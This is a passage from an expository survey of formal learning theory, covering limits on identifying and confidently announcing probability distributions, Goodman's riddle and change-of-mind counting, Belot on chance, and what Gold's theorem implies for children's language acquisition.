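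The learner of digits changes its guess only when another index has more than three times the weight of the current one. If it always named the index with the greatest weight, it might keep switching between two correct indices. For BC success, which allows the learner to keep switching between correct indices, it names a program that combines all the guesses. This program accepts a statement about a probability once guesses with more than half the total weight support it.

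Some fractions have two binary expansions. For example, 1/2 is both 0.1000… and 0.0111…. Barmpalias and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by replacing each 0 with 01 and each 1 with 10, so that no expansion ends in all 0s or all 1s.

They also prove a version for learners that may output any measure that fits the data, whether or not it belongs to the class. The proof uses sources that alternate between the bits of a fixed sequence Z and tosses of a fair coin. Any computable measure that fits such data must eventually assign probability close to 1 to each bit of Z, so a learner that finds such a measure can also find a program for Z.

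### Two learnable classes with an unlearnable union

The equivalence lets us carry results about sequences over to coins. Barmpalias and colleagues use it this way to prove that two learnable classes of coins can have an unlearnable union. Lenore Blum and Manuel Blum had proved the same for computable sequences in 1975.

For example, one class can be the self-describing coins, which a learner identifies by counting the 4s at the start of the bias. The other class consists of coins whose biases also have only 3s and 4s as decimal digits and end in 3s forever, such as 0.343333…. These biases are rational, so the frequency-matching rule identifies them.

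Suppose one learner could identify the digits of every bias in both classes. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program that first prints its own number as a run of 4s followed by a 3. Let σ be the digits printed so far. The program then searches for a number k such that the learner changes its guess if σ is followed by k copies of 3, or by a 4 and then k copies of 3. It prints those extra digits and repeats the search from the new σ.

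Each search ends, because σ333… and σ4333… both belong to the second class. They are different sequences, so the learner must settle on different programs for them, and at least one of these must differ from the learner's guess after σ. The program therefore prints an infinite sequence on which the learner changes its guess infinitely often. But this sequence describes itself, so it belongs to the first class, and the learner should have identified it. So no learner can identify the digits of all these biases, and by the equivalence no learner can identify all the coins.

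Running the two specialised learners side by side is not enough to tell which is right. If the true coin belongs only to the second class, the number of opening 4s in its bias may be the number of a program that gets stuck. The learner for self-describing coins will settle on that program, and the data can never refute it, because the program makes no prediction to test. The combined learner cannot tell such a program from a correct one that is slow.

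## Why the learner cannot announce that it has arrived

Schulte (2005), in *Logically Reliable Inductive Inference*, notes that an inquirer who succeeds in the limit can have the truth without being certain of it, and cites William James's remark that "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer. Barron and Cover's phrase "you know but you don't know you know" describes any such learner.

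A learner could be required to announce its answer with certainty, with a stated confidence (such as 99%) after as many observations as it needs, or with that confidence by a deadline fixed before the data arrive. *Distinguishability of Probability Measures* (Fisher and Van Ness, 1969) draws these distinctions for countable lists of distributions. It considers announcements with and without a chance of error, and waiting times that either have one bound for the whole list or depend on which distribution is true.

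The table shows what is possible for five lists.

| Candidates | Right in the limit | 99% confidence | 99% confidence by a deadline | Certainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| For each i, a source that always prints i | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coins of bias 1/2 and 1/3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Coins of bias 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The same coins and one that never lands heads | Yes | No | No | No |
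| Coins of every rational bias between 0 and 1 | Yes | No | No | No |

### Certainty

Suppose the learner sees some data and announces that p is certainly the source, but another candidate q also gives those data a positive probability. If q is the source, the learner will sometimes see the same data and wrongly make the same announcement. The announcement is safe only if every other candidate gives the data probability 0.

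Coins that can land both ways never meet this condition, however strong the evidence is for one of them. For example, 3,333 heads in 10,000 tosses are about 10²⁴⁶ times as probable with a coin whose probability of heads is 1/3 as with a fair coin.

Vitányi and Chater say that there is in general no point at which a learner can announce with certainty that a probability is correct. There are exceptions, because data can rule out some candidates. If the only candidates are a fair coin and a coin with heads on both sides, the first tail proves that the coin is fair. But if the coin has two heads, the learner can never be sure of it.

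For independent draws, a learner can become certain of a candidate exactly when that candidate can produce some finite set of outcomes that no other candidate can produce in full. This is the condition for finite identification, applied to outcomes. For example, suppose one source picks 1, 2 or 3 at random and another picks 3, 4 or 5. Both can produce a 3, so the learner becomes certain of the source at the first number other than 3.

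Zeugmann (2006) points out in *From Learning in the Limit to Stochastic Finite Learning* that no program can decide in general whether a learner has already converged, even when the data involve no randomness.

### Stated confidence

*On Sequential Distinguishability* (Khan, 1973) gives the standard definition of a confident announcement. For every permitted error ε between 0 and 1, the learner needs a rule for when to stop and what to announce. Whichever candidate is true, the rule must stop almost surely and announce a wrong candidate with probability at most ε.

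When there are only two possible coins, the learner can easily decide when to announce its answer. It waits until the tosses so far are at least 100 times as probable with one coin as with the other, then announces the more probable coin. For biases of 1/2 and 1/3, this takes a little over 80 tosses on average. The chance of a wrong announcement is at most 1%. Each sequence of tosses that leads to one is at most a hundredth as probable with the true coin as with the false one, and the probabilities of all these sequences with the false coin add up to at most 1.

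If the list of candidates is infinite, there may be no stopping rule that keeps its chance of error at or below a fixed level α < 1/2 for every candidate. No such rule exists if some candidate p is a limit of others, meaning that the list contains other candidates at arbitrarily small distances from p. The distance between two distributions here is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. For two coins, this is the difference between their biases.

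To prove this, suppose such a rule exists, and choose a small number ε > 0.

1. If p is the source, the rule stops and announces p with a probability of at least 1 − α. Some of these announcements may come very late, but there is a number N such that the rule announces p within N draws with a probability of at least 1 − α − ε.
2. Take another candidate q whose distance from p is less than ε/N. The distance between N independent draws from p and N from q is at most N times as large, so it is less than ε. If q is the source, the rule therefore still announces p with a probability of at least 1 − α − 2ε.
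3. That announcement is wrong, so the rule's chance of error under q is at least 1 − α − 2ε. Since α is less than 1/2, this exceeds α when ε is small enough, which contradicts the assumption.

For example, suppose a rule with a permitted error of 5% announces 1/2 within 10,000 tosses in 94% of runs with a fair coin. If the list also contains a coin with bias 0.500001, the rule wrongly announces 1/2 in at least 93% of runs with that coin.

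The proof doesn't assume that the rule is computable, so no oracle can help. It applies to the list of all coins with rational biases, where every bias is a limit of others. The frequency-matching rule identifies each of these coins with probability 1, but no rule can announce with even 51% confidence that it has found the right one.

Suppose the list contains coins whose chances of heads are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and so on, plus one coin that never lands heads. Only the coin that never lands heads is a limit of the others. The learner can wait for the first head, which rules that coin out, and eventually announce one of the others with confidence. If no head ever comes, the learner must either never announce an answer or accept a large chance of error on some other coin.

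### When the candidates keep their distance

If each candidate is at least some positive distance from all the others, the learner can announce the true one with any stated confidence. This distance may differ between candidates. For coins, the learner can test the candidates one at a time, in an order that returns to each of them infinitely often. Suppose the mth test concerns a coin at distance d from the nearest other candidate.

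1. The learner takes a fresh batch of tosses, long enough that the frequency of heads strays d/2 or more from the true bias with a probability of at most α/2ᵐ.
2. If the frequency is less than d/2 from the candidate's bias, the learner announces that candidate and stops. Otherwise it goes on to the next test.

A wrong candidate can pass only if the frequency differs from the true bias by more than d/2. The total chance of a wrong announcement is therefore at most α/2 + α/4 + α/8 + … = α. The true candidate has a high chance of passing each of its tests, so the learner almost surely stops.

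In the list 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …, the value closest to 1/2 is 1/6 away. By Hoeffding's inequality, a single test with a 1% chance of error then takes 382 tosses. The value closest to 1/10 is only 1/110 away, so the same test takes about 128,000 tosses.

David Freedman had proved a general version of this result. According to Yarbrough's *Sequential Discrimination with Likelihood Ratios* (1971), a learner can make confident announcements exactly when, for each candidate and each permitted error, a fixed number of draws is enough to test that candidate against all the others at once. Freedman also showed that isolated candidates meet this condition. Yarbrough notes that the converse fails in general, since a learner can sometimes succeed even when one candidate is a limit of the others in a weaker sense. This can't happen with countably many outcomes, because the weaker sense then agrees with the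 one used here.

Wu and Santhanam study a broader problem, in which the learner predicts any property of the source or its next output and must make only finitely many errors. For independent draws, they prove that a learner can announce, with any stated confidence, that it has made its last error if and only if, for each permitted error, the class of sources divides into countably many parts that meet two conditions. The same number of observations must be enough for every source in a part, and the learner must be able to confirm, with any stated confidence, that the source belongs to that part.

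In one of Wu and Santhanam's examples, an insurer must hold enough money to pay the next claim. Suppose the claims are independent and only finitely many amounts are possible, but the insurer doesn't know which. An insurer who always holds the largest amount claimed so far will fall short only finitely often. But by their criterion, the insurer cannot use any stopping rule to conclude, with a stated confidence that holds for every such distribution, that the shortfalls are over. A larger claim could be so rare that it has not yet occurred.

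When observations depend on each other, the exact condition is unknown. *Prediction with Finitely many Errors Almost Surely* (Wu and Santhanam, 2021), the published version of the same work, leaves it as an open problem.

### Deadlines

A learner that can make confident announcements may still have to wait a very long time before making one. Yarbrough notes that the expected wait is finite for many familiar lists of candidates, but at least one list that allows confident announcements contains a candidate under which the expected wait is infinite.

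A deadline is a number of observations that is enough for every candidate. No such number exists for the coins of bias 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …. Suppose the deadline is 1,000 tosses. Coins of bias 1/100,000 and 1/100,001 each show no heads in about 99% of runs. The learner gives the same answer whenever it sees 1,000 tails, so it is wrong about at least one of these coins in about 99% of runs. The same problem arises for every infinite list of coins with different biases, because some of those biases must be arbitrarily close together.

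The table shows how the waiting time grows under the frequency-matching rule. It assumes that 1/2 comes before the true bias on the list and that the observed frequency stays at the true bias. It lists the number of tosses the rule needs to reject 1/2 and, for comparison, the number needed by the best fixed-length test between a fair coin and one with the true bias, if the test is to have a 1% chance of error with either coin.

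| True bias | Distance from 1/2 | Frequency-matching rule | Best test between the two coins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2/5 | 0.1 | 650 | 530 |
| 49/100 | 0.01 | 117,000 | 54,000 |
| 499/1000 | 0.001 | 16.6 million | 5.4 million |
| 4999/10000 | 0.0001 | 2.1 billion | 541 million |

The frequency-matching rule is slower than the best test, but the main difficulty comes from the data. Even the best test needs about 100 times as many tosses when the distance is 10 times smaller.

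The learner may also have to reject other values after 1/2. If the list contains all rationals in order of their denominators, 250/501 comes before 499/1000 and differs from it by about 0.000002, so the rule needs about 7.4 trillion tosses to reject 250/501.

Identification in the limit gives a pointwise guarantee. For each candidate and each permitted error probability η, there is a number N such that the probability of the learner making any error after N observations is at most η. This N may depend on the candidate, whereas a uniform guarantee gives, for each η, one N that works for every candidate.

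Wu and Santhanam prove that a learner with a pointwise guarantee also has uniform guarantees on parts of the class. For any permitted error, the sources form a growing series of parts that together include every source, and each part has its own N. For example, suppose the biases 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4 and 3/4 come first on the list and the true bias is one of them. The closest of these are 1/12 apart, and the frequency-matching rule is right from about toss 4,900 onwards with a probability above 99.9%. That number can't be used as a deadline unless the true bias is known to be among these five.

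A fixed number of tosses is enough to estimate a coin's bias to a given accuracy and confidence. After about 26,500 tosses, the observed frequency is within 0.01 of the true bias with a probability of at least 99%, whatever that bias is. There is no such guarantee after a fixed number of tosses if the learner has to name the bias exactly.

### Bayesian confidence

A confidence of 99% describes how a stopping rule performs over all possible runs. A listener might instead want a 99% chance that a particular announcement is right, given the data that led to it. Wu and Santhanam mention this stronger requirement. When the task is to name the distribution, it requires certainty. If the learner announces p but the source is another candidate that could have produced the same data, the announcement is wrong and has zero chance of being right.

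A Bayesian learner can attach a probability to a particular announcement. Like Horning's learner, it multiplies each candidate's prior by the probability that candidate gives the data. It then rescales the products to add up to 1, which gives the posterior probabilities. If the learner stops and announces a candidate when that candidate's posterior reaches 99%, its chance of error is at most 1%, averaged over candidates in proportion to their priors.

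The learner's average error can be low even if it is almost always wrong when one particular candidate is the source. Suppose the prior gives a fair coin 50%, a coin of bias 0.6 49.9% and a coin of bias 0.501 0.1%. After 250 heads in 500 tosses, the posterior probability of the fair coin is about 99.8%. But over a few hundred tosses, a coin of bias 0.501 behaves so much like a fair coin that the learner will nearly always stop and announce the wrong coin if the 0.501 coin is the source. This adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the average error. A learner with a higher prior for bias 0.501 would have kept tossing.

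Someone who accepts the prior can use the posterior probability to judge whether the learner has arrived, but it doesn't give a guarantee for every candidate. Schulte explains that formal learning theory can treat degrees of belief like any other output of a learner. One can then study whether the learner's degree of belief in the truth approaches 1 without deciding whether 99% is high enough to stop.

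### Stopping with extra knowledge

Extra knowledge about the source can let the learner announce its answer with confidence. If the learner knows that the coin's bias is a fraction with a denominator of at most 10, any two candidates differ by at least 1/90. After about 86,000 tosses, the candidate closest to the observed frequency is correct with probability at least 99%. If the denominator can be as large as 1,000, the same calculation gives about 10.6 trillion tosses.

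Zeugmann applies this idea to learners in general. In stochastic finite learning, the learner reads random examples, with no fixed limit on their number, then gives a single answer and stops. For every target and every distribution in a known class, the answer must be exactly correct with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the permitted probability of error.

One way to build such a learner is to run a learner that succeeds in the limit and calculate when it has probably converged. Suppose the expected number of examples before convergence is at most E. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the learner needs 100E or more is at most 1%. Peter Rossmanith and Zeugmann proved a much better bound for learners that change a guess only when the data contradict it and ignore the order of the examples. Such a learner needs 2tE or more examples with probability at most 2⁻ᵗ, so 14E examples are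 enough for 99% confidence.

The proof divides the examples into blocks of length at most 2E. Each block has a probability of at least 1/2 of being enough on its own for the learner to converge. The order of the blocks doesn't matter, and later examples never make the learner give up a correct guess. The learner can therefore fail to converge after t blocks only if every block would have been insufficient on its own, which has probability at most 2⁻ᵗ.

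Suppose each object has 30 yes-or-no features, and members of a category must have particular values for some of them, such as feature 3 present and feature 8 absent. The other features vary independently, and each is present with probability 1/2. The learner sees only members. It begins by requiring all 30 values of the first example, then drops each requirement that a later example breaks. Zeugmann's formula gives an expected convergence time of at most 8 examples, so the learner can stop after 112 with 99% confidence. A direct calculation shows that just 13 examples are enough, because the chance that any irrelevant feature has the same value in all 13 is at most 30/2¹², or about 0.7%.

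The calculation depends on knowing how often the irrelevant features vary. If one of them were missing from only one member in a billion, the learner would probably mistake it for a requirement after 112 examples, or even after a million.

Zeugmann's main example is pattern languages. A pattern such as 0x1x stands for all strings made by replacing both x's with the same non-empty string of 0s and 1s. The shortest strings in this language are 0010 and 0111. A learner that compares them finds a fixed 0 in the first place, a fixed 1 in the third, and matching changes in the second and fourth, so it guesses 0x1x. The learner must be given a lower bound on the probability that a replacement is a single symbol, and an upper bound, below 1, on the probability that two such replacements are the same. If both bounds are 1/2 and the learner's current pattern has four symbols, Zeugmann's formula lets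 it stop after about 2,300 examples with 99% confidence.

Like the distances between coins, these bounds keep sources for one pattern from coming arbitrarily close to sources for another.

Zeugmann contrasts stochastic finite learning with Leslie Valiant's model of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A PAC learner needs no knowledge of the distribution, but its answer only has to be approximately correct. A stochastic finite learner needs some knowledge of the distribution because its answer must be exact. No learner can PAC-learn the pattern languages, or identify them with certainty after finitely many positive examples.

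### Fast learning without a signal

Even if a learner's chance of error falls very quickly, it may not know when to stop. Kalavasis and colleagues measure how fast the error falls when a learner sees random strings from an unknown language. A learner has an exponential rate if, for every source, its chance of error after n draws is at most

C × e^(−cn),

where the positive numbers C and c may depend on the source's distribution. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, such a bound implies success in the limit.

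Kalavasis and colleagues establish exponential rates for identifying any finite collection of languages and any collection of finite languages. Mehrotra and colleagues state that rates close to exponential are possible for every collection that meets Angluin's condition, even under differential privacy.

The learner can't use these results to decide when to stop, because it doesn't know C and c. Suppose the only candidates are the languages {a} and {a, b}, and the learner guesses {a} until it sees a b. If the language is {a, b} and b has probability r, the chance of error after n draws is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls exponentially. With r = 0.1, it falls below 1% after 44 draws. With r equal to one in a million, that takes about 4.6 million draws. A learner that has seen only a's cannot tell which of these numbers applies, or whether the language contains b.

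## What a guarantee about the limit is worth

A learner can be guaranteed to succeed eventually and still give no sign of whether its current guess is right. Philosophers have long argued about whether such a guarantee is a reason to trust the learner, and linguists and psychologists have long argued about what it implies for children learning to speak.

### Reichenbach's defence of induction

Hans Reichenbach accepted that the next raven may be white no matter how many black ones someone has seen, but he defended inductive rules as a means of finding probabilities. For him, a probability is the limit that a relative frequency approaches in an endless sequence of observations. The "straight rule" estimates it by the frequency so far, so after 33 heads in 99 tosses it estimates 1/3. If the frequency has a limit, the estimates eventually come within any chosen distance of it and stay there.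 If it has no limit, there is no probability to find, and no other rule could do better. The argument does not assume that nature is uniform.

Reichenbach's student Wesley Salmon objected that infinitely many other rules pass the same test. In Schulte's example, a rule estimates the probability of heads as 1 for the first 1,000 tosses, whatever the outcomes, then follows the straight rule and so approaches the same limit. More generally, given any successful learner, any finite data and any guess, however foolish, a second learner can make that guess on those data, copy the first learner on all other data, and also succeed.

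The objection also applies to identification in the limit. A learner could answer 1/3 for the first billion tosses of every coin, then start using the frequency-matching rule, and Vitányi and Chater's guarantee would still hold. So the guarantee alone gives no reason to believe the frequency-matching rule's answer after 10,000 tosses. That reason has to come from results about finite samples, such as Hoeffding's inequality.

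### Methods that fail even in the limit

Philosophers including Putnam, Clark Glymour, Kevin Kelly and Schulte developed formal learning theory, which takes Reichenbach's approach to methods of inquiry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002), the field studies which methods achieve a given goal for a given question, and offers no universal method or axioms of rationality.

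For some questions, success in the limit is the best anyone can achieve. Suppose that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. Any finite collection of swans fits both hypotheses, so no observations can prove or refute either one, and someone who insists on certainty can never answer. A learner can still settle on the right answer by keeping its current guess until more than 70% of the swans so far have the other colour. This works because the exceptions eventually run out, so the common colour's share of the swans seen rises above 70% and stays there.

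The limit standard also rules out some methods. A sceptic who never goes beyond the evidence will never conclude that all ravens are black, even if they are. A learner that keeps each hypothesis until the data contradict it, as a simple reading of Karl Popper would recommend, succeeds with the ravens. But it can fail with the swans, because it may see only black swans, count each as an exception, and still believe that nearly all swans are white.

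Requiring a learner to drop a hypothesis as soon as the data contradict it sounds harmless, but it can prevent the learner from succeeding in the limit. Kelly and Schulte describe a question that a program can answer in the limit but that no learner that meets this requirement can, even one far more powerful than any program. A program may need more data before it can detect a contradiction, and under this requirement it cannot wait.

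These verdicts do not address Salmon's objection, which was about the rules that pass. Learning theorists therefore add the goal of changing one's mind as rarely as possible while converging to the truth.

### Goodman's riddle

Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show how little we can conclude from evidence alone. Schulte's version has a different grue for each number t. Emeralds are grue(t) if the first t examined are green and all later ones are blue. If the first ten are green, they fit "all green", grue(10), grue(11) and so on equally well. The riddle is why anyone should predict that the next one will be green.

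Schulte assumes that the emeralds are either all green or all grue(t) for some t. The table shows how many times the output of each of three rules changes. Once a blue emerald appears, each rule outputs the correct grue(t).

| Rule while all emeralds so far are green | If all are green | If all are grue(5) | If all are grue(10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guess "all green" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After n emeralds, guess grue(n) | Never settles | 4 | 9 |
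| Guess grue(5) for the first five, then "all green" | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The rule that always predicts the next emerald will be blue fails in the limit if all emeralds are green. The rule that starts with grue(5) succeeds in every case, and does best if grue(5) is true, but it may need two changes, while the natural rule never needs more than one.

Any successful rule that guesses a grue hypothesis when only green emeralds have been observed may have to change its guess twice. If the observed emeralds continue to be green, the rule must eventually switch to "all green", because otherwise it would fail if all emeralds were green. If blue emeralds then appear, it must switch again. So a successful rule that changes its guess at most once must either guess "all green" or make no guess as long as every observed emerald has been green.

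Schulte concludes that the goal determines what a learner should infer but not when. A cautious learner may wait for 1,000 emeralds before it commits itself. We can add speed as a second goal by rejecting a rule if another successful rule always settles on its final answer at least as early and sometimes earlier. Only the natural rule meets both goals, because a learner that withholds its guess loses time.

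Goodman pointed out that the choice of words seems arbitrary, since people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (first blue, then green) would describe green as the colour that changes. This doesn't affect Schulte's argument, because a learner changes its mind equally often in either vocabulary.

The argument depends on which sequences are possible. Suppose the emeralds either are all grue(10) or follow that pattern up to some point and have the opposite colours from then on. "All green" is one of these possibilities, because it departs from grue(10) after the tenth emerald. By the same reasoning as before, to be sure of changing its guess at most once, a learner that has seen five green emeralds must now either guess grue(10) or make no guess. Schulte's solution therefore works for people who already agree on the possibilities, but it gives no reason to prefer his set to this one.

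It is also debatable whether every change of mind is a failure. Konstantin Genin and Kelly count only changes from a true hypothesis to a false one. By this count, a learner could guess grue(1), grue(2) and so on up to grue(1,000) before switching to "all green", without ever giving up a true hypothesis. Avoiding only this kind of change is easier to defend as a goal, but it no longer solves the riddle, although it still settles the case of the ravens. A learner that has seen only black ravens and guesses that some raven is not black must eventually switch to "all ravens are black". If a white raven then appears, the learner has given up a true hypothesis for a false one.

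Counting changes of mind also gives a definition of simplicity that does not depend on language. The procedure starts with a set of hypotheses, removes each one that some finite data would establish, and repeats this with those that remain. In the riddle, the first round removes the grue hypotheses, because a blue emerald establishes which of them is true, and the second removes "all green". Hypotheses removed later count as simpler. If the procedure removes everything in n + 1 rounds, some learner needs at most n changes of mind. A learner that achieves the minimum number of changes always names the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, or names none.

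### From emeralds to coins

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this procedure usually cannot start when the data are random. If the candidates are coins of bias 1/2 and 1/3, no finite sequence of flips can establish either one, so the first round removes nothing.

There is also no upper limit on how many times the learner changes its guess. If the tosses look typical of a fair coin for long enough, a successful learner must guess 1/2. If they then look typical of the other coin for long enough, it must guess 1/3, and so on for any number of rounds. Both coins can produce every finite sequence, so each number of changes has a positive probability.

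An argument close to Schulte's still works when one hypothesis would leave almost unmistakable evidence. Suppose a machine either tosses a fair coin forever or does so for a while and then prints only heads. After n tosses, a learner can guess "fair forever" unless the sequence ends in a run of at least 4 + 2 log₂ n heads. After 1,000 tosses, the threshold is 24 heads. The chance that a fair coin ever produces such a run is less than 1%, so the learner changes its mind at most once with a probability above 99%. A learner that starts by predicting a switch must almost surely change to "fair forever" if no switch occurs. If the machine then switches late enough, that learner will almost certainly have to change back.

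Genin and Kelly have also adapted the theory to random data by looking at a learner's probability of being right after n observations. A learner identifies the truth "in chance" if, for every possible source, this probability approaches 1 as n grows. Like Horning's result, this is slightly weaker than settling on the truth almost surely. Genin studies drops in this probability as the sample grows, rather than changes of mind. In the encyclopedia's example, a test with 1,000 patients has a 90% chance of detecting that a vaccine works, but the same test with 1,500 patients has only an 80% chance. Common statistical methods have such drops, but Genin shows that in many situations a learner can keep each drop below any chosen size.

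The frequency-matching rule can also become less likely to be right as it sees more data. If a coin is fair and 1/2 comes first on the list, the rule is certain to answer 1/2 for the first eight tosses. At the ninth, the margin falls to 0.494, so nine heads or nine tails would make the rule reject 1/2, and its chance of being right drops to 99.6%.

Schulte reports that Kelly's analysis supports a standard practice in statistics. To find out whether a quantity is exactly zero, a statistician withholds judgment until the data count against zero, which minimizes changes of mind. Zero stands out here because the other possible values come arbitrarily close to it. On a list of all rational biases, every candidate has others arbitrarily close to it, so none stands out in this way. After 100 tosses, the frequency-matching rule selects 1/2 over 0.501 only because of the order of the list, and the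 goal of minimizing changes of mind does not determine that order.

### Beliefs about chance

Many philosophers hold that someone who knows only that a coin's chance of heads is 1/3 should have confidence 1/3 in heads. David Lewis called a general form of this norm the Principal Principle. Lewis also thought facts about chance are facts about patterns in the whole history of the world. In *Unprincipled*, Belot (2024) asks whether any agent with the powers of a computer can satisfy the norm on this view of chance.

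Belot models a history as an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. A theory of chance assigns some histories a measure, their law of chance. Under what Belot calls Computable Frequentism, a history in which the frequency of 0s approaches a computable number r has the law of a coin that produces 0 with probability r. The agent begins with a prior, a measure that gives every finite sequence a positive probability. The norm requires that the prior's probabilities, conditional on a given law holding, match those of the law.

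Belot proves that a prior can do this only if there are countably many laws and the prior gives each one positive weight, as a mixture does. Such priors exist for coins with computable bias, but no such prior is computable.

The proof uses an argument that Putnam made against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. No program can learn to predict every computable sequence, because another program can run it and print the opposite of each bit it predicts. Belot shows that a computable prior giving every computable coin a positive weight would let a program learn to predict the binary digits of every computable bias, so no such prior can exist.

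Applying the norm only to laws that the agent initially considers possible, as one response proposes, makes it too weak. An agent who is certain from the start that the coin is fair would comply, and would stay certain after a million heads. Belot prefers to require learning, meaning that the agent's forecasts of the next observation must almost surely converge to the true chances, whichever law holds.

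A computable prior can meet this requirement for all coins. One example is the measure of the machine described earlier, which picks a bias uniformly at random. Its forecasts converge to the coin's true bias. This prior gives every exact bias probability 0, so an agent who uses it learns to forecast without ever identifying the coin. But no computable prior meets even this requirement if the laws include a deterministic one for every computable sequence.

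Defenders of Lewis's position can accept fewer laws or a weaker norm, or explain how rationality can demand something that no program can do. The last option is coherent if the norm describes an ideal, but then a computable agent cannot follow it. The weaker norm is open to Salmon's objection, since a prior can forecast 99% heads for the first 1,000 tosses, however they land, and still converge afterwards.

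*Algorithmic Randomness, Exchangeability, and the Principal Principle* (2025) derives the norm instead of assuming it. It combines exchangeable beliefs, which give a sequence of outcomes the same probability in any order, with a law of chance that excludes histories without the right kind of randomness. The derivation may explain why belief should follow chance, but Belot's theorem still applies. An exchangeable prior can be computable, as the uniform prior is, but not if it gives positive weight to every computable bias.

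### Whether children need innate constraints

English speakers often shorten "want to" to "wanna", as in "Which team do you wanna beat?". Native speakers typically reject "Which team do you wanna win?", but a child who has also heard "Which team do you want to win?" might conclude that the short form is possible there. Children get little useful correction and tend to ignore what they get. If a child's grammar allows too much, no correct sentence will contradict it. Many linguists have concluded that children must be born with constraints that rule such grammars out.

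Johnson (2004), in *Gold’s Theorem and Cognitive Science*, sets out the argument in five steps:

1. If nothing constrains language acquisition, then either children have negative evidence, which tells them what is not a sentence, or natural languages are unlearnable.
2. Any such constraints must be innate.
3. Children have no negative evidence.
4. Natural languages are learnable.
5. So there are innate constraints on language acquisition.

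Gold's theorem, which concerns learning from correct sentences alone, appears to establish the first step.

Some philosophers have replied that children can use indirect evidence. Jesse Prinz suggests that a child might predict what adults will say and treat a failed prediction as a sign that a rule is wrong. Fiona Cowie suggests that general preferences among hypotheses could be enough. Johnson answers that Gold's theorem covers every possible learner, including those with these habits. That is correct for arbitrary texts, but when sentences come at random and the learner knows how rare they can be, the absence of a sentence is informative, as Kapur and Bilardi's learner shows. Prinz's proposal therefore needs assumptions about both how children think and what they hear.

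Johnson himself objects that the argument uses "learnable" in two senses. In Gold's sense, a class of languages is identifiable if some learner eventually settles on the right one in every possible environment. The sense that matters to psychology, which Johnson calls "acquirable", requires that nearly every normal child in nearly every normal environment learn the language, or something close enough, between the ages of about one and five. James Morgan has estimated that this learning takes about 4,280,000 sentences.

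Neither property implies the other. Identifiability allows any learner and any finite delay, but the learner must succeed even in environments that no child will ever meet. Acquirability excludes those environments and accepts an approximate result, but ordinary children must reach it within a few years. Gold's theorem supports the argument's first step only if "learnable" means identifiable. Everyday experience supports the fourth step only if the word means acquirable, so one of the two steps is unsupported if the word keeps the same meaning throughout.

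Johnson compares this to Kurt Gödel's proof that no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic. Real calculators still work well because the truths they miss do not come up in ordinary use. The texts that cause every learner to fail may likewise never occur in a child's life. Gold's theorem does not support the second step either, because his model does not represent whether a constraint is innate.

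This undermines a popular argument for innate constraints but doesn't show that there are none. Vitányi and Chater give a separate reason for doubt, which is that many exceptions in language are arbitrary, such as the one that rules out "I enjoy to sing". No innate principle could plausibly distinguish "enjoy" from "like", so children must be able to learn at least some restrictions from what they hear.

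### Testing the claim that there is no logical problem

Vitányi and Chater go further and say that their theorem on independent draws shows there is no "logical" problem in learning a language with exceptions from correct sentences alone. If a "logical" problem is one that no learner could solve, they are right, provided their assumptions hold. But Johnson's distinction also applies to their theorem, which shows that certain distributions are identifiable. That does not imply that children can acquire the languages.

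Their guarantee also requires independent sentences. Vitányi and Chater acknowledge that independent draws are a poor approximation of the successive sentences and chapters of a novel. The sentences of a conversation also depend on one another, because a question calls for an answer and "she" refers to someone already mentioned. Their theorem for dependent data covers such sources, but it guarantees only a measure that fits what the learner has heard, and that measure's forecasts may take arbitrarily long to become accurate.

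The learner also needs a list that contains the true distribution. A defender of innate constraints could rightly say that this list is itself a constraint the learner must have from the start. Bienvenu and colleagues' impossibility theorem shows that no algorithm can succeed without some restriction. But the restriction can be very broad. A list of all primitive recursive distributions is not specific to language and would serve equally well for learning about images or the weather. The identification theorem therefore counts against the claim that the constraints must be specific to language, but not against the claim that there must be some.

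Identifying the distribution also does not guarantee knowing the grammar. Vitányi and Chater say that a learner who identifies the source knows which sentences are acceptable, but this holds only if speakers never make mistakes. If adults sometimes say "I enjoy to sing" by accident, the sentence has a positive probability, and a common mistake may be more frequent than a correct but unusual sentence. Even with perfect knowledge of the probabilities, the learner could not use them alone to separate grammatical sentences from errors.

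Finally, the theorem allows unlimited time and data. In the earlier example, the frequency-matching rule needed 16.6 million sentences to rule out "I enjoy to sing", almost four times Morgan's estimate of 4.28 million. A test designed for rare sentences would need far fewer. If a grammar gives some construction a probability of one in a million, the chance of never hearing it in 4.28 million sentences is about 1.4%. A child may therefore hear enough evidence for some restrictions and not for others, so each case has to be estimated separately.

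### Estimates for particular restrictions

*The probabilistic analysis of language acquisition* (Hsu, Chater and Vitányi, 2010), the preprint of their 2011 article, reports such estimates. They come from earlier work by Hsu and Chater that uses the minimum description length rule. They do not depend on the article's theorem about all computable distributions, which later turned out to be false.

The rule weighs the length of a grammar against the length of the data encoded with it. English speakers shorten "going to" in "I'm gonna leave" but not in "I'm going to the store". A grammar that allows "gonna" everywhere is shorter than one with this restriction, but it needs a little extra code for every sentence like the one about the store, to record that the speaker did not shorten the phrase. If the restriction takes 300 bits to state and saves half a bit per relevant sentence, the learner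 adopts it after 600 such sentences, or three years for a child who hears 200 of them a year.

Hsu and Chater made this calculation for restrictions on 17 constructions that linguists have debated. Recordings of speech to children contained enough examples of only four constructions, so they took the frequencies from a corpus of 385 million words of American English, 90% of it written. Some restrictions appeared learnable within a few years, while others appeared to take longer than a human life, up to 3,800 years for the restriction on "wanna".

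The estimated times depend on how many symbols the child's grammar already contains. Hsu and colleagues assume 100,000. With 200, all the times fall by about half, so the researchers treat them as a ranking of difficulty and not as real durations.

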